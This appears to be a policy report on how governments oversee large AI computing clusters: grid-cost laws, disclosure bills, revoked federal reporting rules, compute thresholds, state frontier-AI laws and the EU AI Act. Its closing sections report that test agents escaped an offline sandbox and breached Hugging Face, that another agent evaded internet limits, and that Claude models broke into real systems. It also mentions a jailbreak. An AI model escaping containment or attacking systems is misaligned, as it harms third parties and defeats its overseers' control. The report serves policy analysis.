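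A second part of the section deals with retail service, which also covers new power plants and local wires. Utilities may not pass a data centre's incremental costs to other customers, and must obtain financial assurances before they build. An operator that leaves early must still pay what it owes. According to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform*, these protections apply to sites that connect on or after 3 December 2026. They therefore don't cover the existing connections of the sites at the top of Epoch AI's ranking, although FERC's transmission pricing may apply to existing customers once the final rule is in force.

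The act applies to a "computational load site", according to Altcoinlog's *New US law makes crypto miners pay their own grid costs* (2026), which quotes the final text. The term includes AI training, other data-centre computing and cryptocurrency mining, but excludes computers that merely support another business. FERC must still define which of these customers are eligible for the new transmission rates.

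Published accounts differ on the size threshold. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives a threshold of 20 MW, while Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* finds no consumption threshold for the transmission rates. The September draft probably explains the difference. According to Legal 500, it had no threshold for FERC's transmission pricing but had a 20 MW threshold for the retail protections, based on the combined demand of sites under common ownership. The safest reading is that FERC will set the threshold for the federal pricing rule.

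The draft also covered only sites connected to the bulk-power system (the high-voltage grid), and Coin Insider describes the final act the same way. A cluster that ran entirely on its own turbines would seem to fall outside the definition. If so, the act gives developers one more reason to generate power on site, which makes disputes like the one in Southaven more likely elsewhere.

The sums are too small to change many decisions about whether to build. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the act, cited an estimate that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra $35 billion is roughly the capital cost of Colossus 2. The act also confirms state powers that could matter more. A state may require a data centre to supply its own new generating capacity, cap the power it draws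 from the grid, or put it behind other large industrial customers in the queue for connection.

Congress may already be narrowing the act. On the day it was signed, the Senate passed S. 5848, which would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services from paying for grid upgrades. In *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, a climate-politics blog post opposing the bill, Johnson (2026) expected a House vote around 8 December. He quotes an analysis by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP in the Southaven case, which warns that the exemption could cover cloud services and companies that run AI models for users, though Earthjustice calls the effect uncertain.

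The act's permitting provisions make some lawsuits harder. Challengers generally have 150 days to contest a federal environmental review, and a court that finds a violation will ordinarily send the review back to the agency and leave the approval in force. But courts can still grant preliminary relief for violations of other federal laws, so a Clean Air Act suit such as the NAACP's should remain possible. The act also lets state-issued wastewater permits last ten years, up from five.

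### Bills that would require disclosure

Public records of energy and water use are scattered across many offices, and two pending bills would gather more of them in one place. H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would cover sites above 50 MW, which is enough power for about 33,000 H100s. The Senate bill, S. 5054, would cover sites starting at 25 MW.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183. The bill would apply to any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment and exceeds 50 MW in either peak load or rated capacity. Because a site rarely draws its full capacity, an operator could report the lower number if the bill used only one measure. The words "connected group" should also prevent a company from splitting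 one campus into several small ones, though the bill would need to define "connected" to settle whether it covers linked data centres that are far apart.

The bill would require operators to report every year to the EPA on the "full range of environmental impacts", and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. That exception is a likely weak point, since Google's water figures in The Dalles were also claimed as a trade secret. An operator that failed to report would first be asked to do so. Six months after the due date, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amount and provides no money for the work.

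A 2024 Senate bill on the same subject proposed only voluntary reporting, with no threshold or penalties. The mandatory version also has a Senate counterpart, S. 4727, from Senator Ed Markey. A discussion draft from Markey's office, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, goes much further and would require data centres above 50 MW to obtain a federal certificate under the Federal Communications Commission. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control the House, which improves the prospects of a mandatory version there.

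BAAJA already contains a narrower duty, which according to Edwards will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately from other sales. Operators have less opportunity to withhold this information because the utilities file the reports. But sales figures would leave out the electricity a site generates for itself, which is most of the supply at Southaven.

### Whether this amounts to oversight of AI

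These bodies arguably already oversee advanced AI in the way that matters most, because a cluster can't train models without power. New York's hold stops large clusters as effectively as a ban on training would, at least within the state. A state that caps a site's electricity also caps its computing, and a grid operator that interrupts supply can interrupt a training run.

But the officials can use these powers only for their legal purposes. An air regulator may refuse a turbine because of its nitrogen oxides, but not because the model it powers is dangerous. The same limit applies to arguments in a cluster's favor. In Brown's first October ruling, when the Justice Department argued that the cluster served the military, she answered that "the Court does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant". A plaintiff's objection to what SpaceXAI trains would presumably be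 irrelevant too.

Outsiders can use the records to estimate a cluster's size. The NAACP's complaint lists 495 MW for the first 27 turbines, enough to power about 330,000 H100s or a larger number of newer chips. But outsiders cannot tell from that figure or a water permit whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. The laws that mention AI hardly help, because BAAJA and H.R. 9183 name training and deployment only to distinguish data centres from factories and other large consumers, and an operator that does either meets the definition.

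S. 5848 could make the distinction between training models and serving users matter for the first time. If sites that mainly serve users were exempt and sites that mainly train models were not, FERC would have to ask what each cluster is for, and would probably have to rely on the operator's answer. That answer could soon be out of date, as Colossus 1's switch from training to rental showed.

In seeking to keep the turbines running in the Southaven case, the Justice Department disclosed that the US military had used a version of Grok in its operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon relies on it for intelligence and targeting. SpaceXAI would not have had to report this military use in any permit application.

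## Does anyone have to report a cluster to the government?

As of early December 2026, companies appear to have no general federal duty to tell the US government that they have a large cluster, where it is or how much computing it can do. President Biden created such a duty by executive order in October 2023, and the Commerce Department used it to run one confidential survey and draft a permanent rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

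### Biden's order and its legal basis

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden gave the US Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, would have to report on their training plans, security and safety tests. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would have to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

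The hardware duty applied regardless of the owner's own plans for AI. A company that rented out a large cluster and never trained a model would have had to report it, just as a developer would.

Biden left the lasting definition of a cluster to the Commerce Secretary and set an interim one. A cluster fell under the duty if it met all of these conditions:

- its machines were physically together in a single data centre;
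- a data-centre network of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively";
- its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them. The theoretical maximum is the chips' listed speed, so an owner could not avoid reporting by leaving chips idle or using them inefficiently. The interim threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

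Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. For this part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a declared emergency.

For the reports on domestic clusters, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the government to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of US industry's ability to support defence. An earlier president had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also runs export controls. BIS already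 used it to survey other industries about their staff, finances and supply chains.

BIS had to connect AI clusters to defence, and it explained the connection in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software are building AI models into their products. Other governments are doing the same, so American suppliers need capable and reliable models to keep up. BIS concluded that the government must know how many companies have such models, plan to develop them or own hardware that could produce them.

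On this reasoning, a cluster report is mainly a way to measure industrial capacity. BIS said it might use the reports to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of models. Section 705 let BIS collect information but not block anything, so a company that had filed its report could go on building.

### One survey and a draft rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. BIS says the recipients were companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The law firm WSGR describes them slightly more broadly, as major AI developers and computing providers. If BIS chose recipients based on their models, it could have missed a company that owned a cluster but trained no models.

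At the time, public attention went mostly to the models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) presented the new duty as one about safety tests. But WSGR, drawing partly on the survey to predict what BIS would ask in future, also lists the clusters a company owned or planned to acquire and its hardware capacity for developing models. Other topics include cybersecurity, control over a model's parameters, and tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons or find software vulnerabilities.

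The answers are not public. Section 705 forbids BIS from publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. It kept Biden's figure for capacity and changed some of the other conditions:

| | Executive Order 14110, interim definition | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
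| Who reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster | US persons and companies that acquire, develop or come into possession of one |
| Location of machines | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Timing | No interval for cluster reports | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

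A company would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, naming any qualifying cluster or training run under way or planned for the following six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

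BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that their reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one employee. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes that a company that failed to comply could be fined up to $10,000, or a responsible person could be imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is small for a company that owns a cluster worth billions, but the prison term might concern its executives.

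Six months' notice also would not always have let BIS learn of a cluster before construction began, though BIS would probably have learned of most clusters before they started running. If a company had decided in late April to build a cluster in about six months, as fast as xAI built Colossus 2, its first report would have been due on 15 July, when the cluster was almost half finished. The company could have switched it on in October.

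The draft was weakest on what BIS would learn about the cluster itself. BIS's follow-up questions had to cover a list of topics, which concerned models or national-security risks in general. The list omitted location and total capacity, which Biden had named explicitly, although BIS was free to add them. The draft also did not require owners to name their tenants. For a site like Colossus 1, SpaceXAI would have had to report the hardware. Anthropic, as the tenant, would clearly have had to report if it used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. If it only served its users there, its duty would have depended on whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster, a word that BIS did not define.

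### How large a cluster is 10^20 operations per second?

Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the threshold as 100 exaflops, or 10^20 operations per second. How many chips that takes depends on the number format. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, both without sparsity.

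16-bit: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s

Neither Biden nor BIS specified the number format. Biden's order also did not mention sparsity, which doubles the listed speed again. An official could therefore have read the original threshold as anywhere from 25,000 to 100,000 chips. BIS narrowed the range to between 50,000 and 100,000. The words "theoretical maximum" point to the lower number wherever a company can train with 8-bit arithmetic, but an owner with 70,000 chips could reasonably have asked which reading applied.

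At 1.5 kW per chip, 50,000 to 100,000 H100s need about 75 to 150 MW. PJM's proposed registry would start at 50 MW, so grid officials would learn about clusters that would have been too small to report to BIS.

The threshold was very high for its time. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, with about 24,000 H100s, would have fallen just short even on the strictest reading. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 is now almost three times the threshold on the 100,000-chip reading, New Carlisle about eight times and Colossus 2 about eleven times. If the definition were still in force, all three would have to be reported, whichever number format BIS chose.

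The thresholds for clusters and models roughly match. 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in about a month, so the hardware report would have helped BIS identify companies able to pass it. A company with a tenth of the chips could also pass it, but would need most of a year.

### What the revocation ended, and what remains

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to his notice to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*). Three days later, he signed another order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one and look for actions that conflicted with or obstructed his policy (Federal Register, 2025). National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted soon afterwards that lawyers were still assessing the revocation's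 full effect.

Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect reports on clusters, the interim thresholds lapsed, and BIS lost one of the authorities it had cited for its draft rule. BIS doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

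The Defense Production Act and the older delegation of its powers to Commerce did not depend on Biden's order. A president could therefore order another survey without a new statute, provided Congress has kept section 705 in force, which expires unless renewed. According to Trump's notice, the emergency behind the planned reports on foreign cloud customers also outlasted the revocation. The next president could cancel any such order, so a lasting register of clusters would need an act of Congress.

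Any answers from January 2024 are now badly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would make it about fourteen times what it was that month.

Federal policy has since relied on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs agencies to protect government systems and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the resulting scrutiny of new models before release as voluntary. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The same law firm describes the accord as a light approach that Trump himself called "self-policing".

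Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), the order imposes no obligations on private parties, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to him. As these lawyers and researchers describe them, none of the 2026 measures requires the owner of a cluster to register it.

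AI companies may still owe the government other information, such as details about their models or security incidents. H.R. 9183, the bill that Broadband Breakfast covered, would add yearly environmental reports if Congress passed it. BIS's November 2026 export rule requires US companies that receive advanced chips in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same rule can require a licence for computing equal to only about 750 H100s, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company has no comparable duty to report a cluster in Tennessee to BIS, even one with a thousand times as many chips.

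### Is computing still the right thing to measure?

Anyone who wanted to revive the duty would have to choose a threshold, and several researchers now doubt that a fixed amount of computing is a good one. Part of the problem is algorithmic efficiency: as training methods improve, developers need less computing for the same result. Suppose the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. A result that took 10^26 FLOP would then take, three years later:

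10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The yearly rate is uncertain, and small differences compound. If the compute needed fell by a factor of two each year, the same result would still take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. At a factor of five, it would take only 8 × 10^23. The gain may also differ between tasks and between small and large models, so a regulator cannot use a single rate to determine exactly how far to lower a threshold.

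The same arithmetic applies to hardware. At a factor of three, a company could repeat the month's work of 100,000 H100s with about 3,700 of them. These would need less than 6 MW, far below every threshold that BIS, PJM or New York has proposed for clusters or data centres.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months, a 64-fold increase over three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses models below the threshold that can now do what only the largest could do when lawmakers set it.

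Regulators can't fix both problems just by changing the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Raising it would exempt developers of ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

Developers can also improve a model's results after its main training by letting it reason for longer, attempt a problem many times, or use tools and a memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that abilities increasingly depend on inference, the stage when a model produces answers. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training under one design might require only 10^24 under another that uses more computing for each answer. These figures are an illustration rather than a measurement, but if they are even roughly right, a model could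 have the ability with a hundredth of the training computing that a threshold assumes. Ansari also cites Hooker, who goes further and disputes that training computing has any stable relationship to risk.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for good results, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model has to produce many attempts, which takes the same kind of computing as answering users. BIS partly anticipated this in its 2024 draft, which defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the draft applied the threshold to a "training run" without making clear whether a developer should add reinforcement learning to the earlier training of the same model. Two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would pass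 the threshold only if they were added together.

These objections apply most strongly to thresholds for models. A cluster has the same maximum capacity whether its chips train a model, generate attempts for reinforcement learning or answer questions, so a shift from training to inference would not remove it from a register based on capacity. SpaceXAI would have to register Colossus 1 even though the tenant may use it mainly to serve customers. Greater efficiency is still a problem because it lets smaller clusters produce the same models. Thresholds that apply to each site separately can also miss training spread over many sites.

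Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to select whom to examine, not measure danger. Ansari partly agrees, calling training thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that is necessary but not sufficient. Ansari cites Pistillo and colleagues, who would combine thresholds with tests of what models can do and monitoring after release. Unlike those tests, a compute threshold can be applied before a model is finished.

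How accurate a reporting threshold has to be depends on what a company must do after crossing it. If the company needed a licence, errors would do serious harm to both the company and the public. Under the BIS proposal, the company would have had to send an email and answer some questions. That would take about eight weeks' work a year, which is a small burden for a company with billions to spend on chips, so a regulator can accept examining some harmless clusters. This is an argument for setting the threshold low, and for lowering it as methods improve.

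At most about 200 clusters worldwide could have reached 100,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026, and at most about 5,500 could have reached 3,700. These limits come from dividing Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide sales to that date, 20.2 million H100-equivalents, by each threshold. The true numbers must be far smaller, because many chips are in much larger clusters and others are in none that qualify. A register at the higher threshold would be short, and a national agency could manage the longer one at the lower threshold if the form were short.

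The defence is less convincing for narrow models that are dangerous even though they take little computing to train. Biden acknowledged this problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. About 100 H100s could perform that many operations in a month at 40% utilisation, and no plausible register of large clusters would include a machine that small. BIS left these models out of its 2024 proposal and planned a separate survey for them.

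A screen also depends on companies reporting honestly. Ansari points out in the paper on hardware that the US, EU and British approaches all relied on self-reported numbers, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari also credits Biden's order with proving that governments can run such reporting. That seems generous for a single survey whose answers nobody outside the government can inspect. BIS could legally check what companies told it, because section 705 covers inspecting premises as well as records. Its draft rule provided for emailed notifications and written questions, but not visits.

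## Who oversees the training and internal use of models inside a cluster?

As of early December 2026, the main legal duties for work inside a cluster come from the European Union and California. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four apply to the company that develops a model, even if it rents the machines, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1.

The laws cover developers based on how much computing they use to train models, but many of the legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model. Before that, the developer may train the model for months and then let its own staff use it to write software or do research.

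| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | Training above 10^25 FLOP |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | The same, plus a company disclosure filed with the state | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Notify the Commission; document training; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents |
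| Enforcer | Attorney general | New office in the financial services department; attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties a year later | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
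| Model still in training | Covers the developer, but few duties apply to the unfinished model | As in California | As in California | Notification can fall due before training ends |
| Model used only inside the company | Yes | Yes, at least through the framework | Probably, as in California | Doubtful |

### California's law and the two modelled on it

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. The developer must count the compute used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original run. This settles whether separate stages of training count together, which BIS's 2024 draft left open.

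A company therefore comes under the law as soon as it starts a large enough run. It is less clear whether the unfinished model is covered, because the law defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s would take about 58 days at 40% utilisation, and the model would be below the threshold for the first 29. If the model caused an incident in that time, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the incident, since the law only encourages reports about smaller models.

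The law is stronger on internal use. A large developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews those risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it handles a model that gets around human oversight. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This appears to be the only regular report that a US public body can legally demand about models that never leave the company.

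The developer still carries out the assessment and reports on itself. It may propose another "reasonable schedule" for sending summaries, and can rely on the state to keep them confidential. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on serious incidents, without names.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, death or bodily injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape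 monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general enforces the law, according to a legislative analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about 35 minutes of the rent Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX. A court order or a public finding would probably worry a developer more than the fine. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such disputes are hard for outsiders to judge because the company writes the framework it has to obey.

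New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so a company's New York framework must cover internal use too. The main difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and the office can make its own rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office will share enforcement with the attorney general. Legislators cut the original bill's penalties to a tenth, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). A developer that fails to file its company disclosure will owe $1,000 a day.

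Illinois is the first state to require someone other than the developer to check compliance. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, and so could confirm that it followed its framework without deciding whether the framework was good enough. The act also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

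In case California's threshold becomes outdated, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from January 2027. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

### What the EU requires

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. But a company has to reserve chips for a run of that size well in advance, so it will usually know beforehand that the model will meet the threshold, and the deadline can fall before training ends.

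The provider must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request. The documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, where the training data came from, the amount of computing used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. These records come closer to describing a cluster's work than anything a US authority can routinely demand, though the list does not expressly include the cluster's location or owner. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

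The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and obtain access to the source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Whether the Commission has used these powers against any developer is unconfirmed.

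The act is weakest on models that their developers never sell or offer to others. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also suggests that a model used for purely internal processes may not be covered, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both Californian and EU law, reflects this limit. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight.

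### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

The federal government has no equivalent law. It relies mainly on agreements between AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to unreleased models. CAISI can look for dangerous abilities, but a company could leave its agreement.

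That month the White House also drafted an order inviting companies to share models up to 90 days before public release. Trump postponed it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The version he signed in early June, Executive Order 14409, asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a classified process for testing models. The request to submit models is tied to their release, so it would not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

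The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September does cover training. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
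- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

On paper, the accord goes further into a company's daily work than SB 53 does, but it has no penalty, and the chain of reporting ends with the company's own board. The signatories agreed only that it may "over time" make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

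On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. They do not describe the force as having any authority over companies or training runs. The FTC has more power and has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories.

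### An export order without a procedure

In June 2026 the government took two models off the market, although it had no standing procedure for doing so. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 ignore its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed export controls on both models.

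Anthropic could not separate foreign users, or its own foreign employees, from everyone else in real time, so it cut off public access worldwide. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so an order of this kind can also restrict which employees use a model inside the lab. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training, and staff who are US citizens could presumably have kept using the models.

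The government's conditions changed within two weeks. White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted companies and public bodies to use Mythos 5. Four days later, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, the department lifted the controls entirely but reserved the right to reconsider.

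Supporters of stronger oversight could take some comfort that the government acted within days when it thought a model was dangerous. But a company could not have known in advance what standard it had to meet. Four House members from both parties asked for the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Dean Ball, who had written much of Trump's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, without a formal order.

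### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious test of these arrangements so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models, running as AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), found a way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

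According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that agents in one of its own tests were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. No government body was part of this sequence of events.

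OpenAI then chose who would investigate. It first gave two days on site to two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. METR's *Featured Research* dates their report to 26 August and states that METR accepts no payment for such work.

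OpenAI also decided when to stop and when to restart. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, two days after METR's report, as OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after another agent evaded internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause most work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no law required anyone else to confirm that judgement.

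Anthropic similarly decided on its own to stop external cybersecurity tests after Claude models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that the company had restarted the tests by the end of August. These pauses are evidence that companies will give up some speed for safety. They also confirm that, in practice, the developer decides when to stop and when to resume.

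State attorneys general may have had more say over training and testing at OpenAI than they appear to have used. When OpenAI restructured, they obtained commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control of safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors those commitments, argues that they cover how OpenAI tests an unreleased model and how soon it resumes training. It says that OpenAI employees made these decisions during the incident and that the nonprofit must answer for them.

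The attorneys general have since become the most active public overseers. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Alabama went further and issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the full extent of such incidents is unknown, partly because OpenAI has not answered his office's "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

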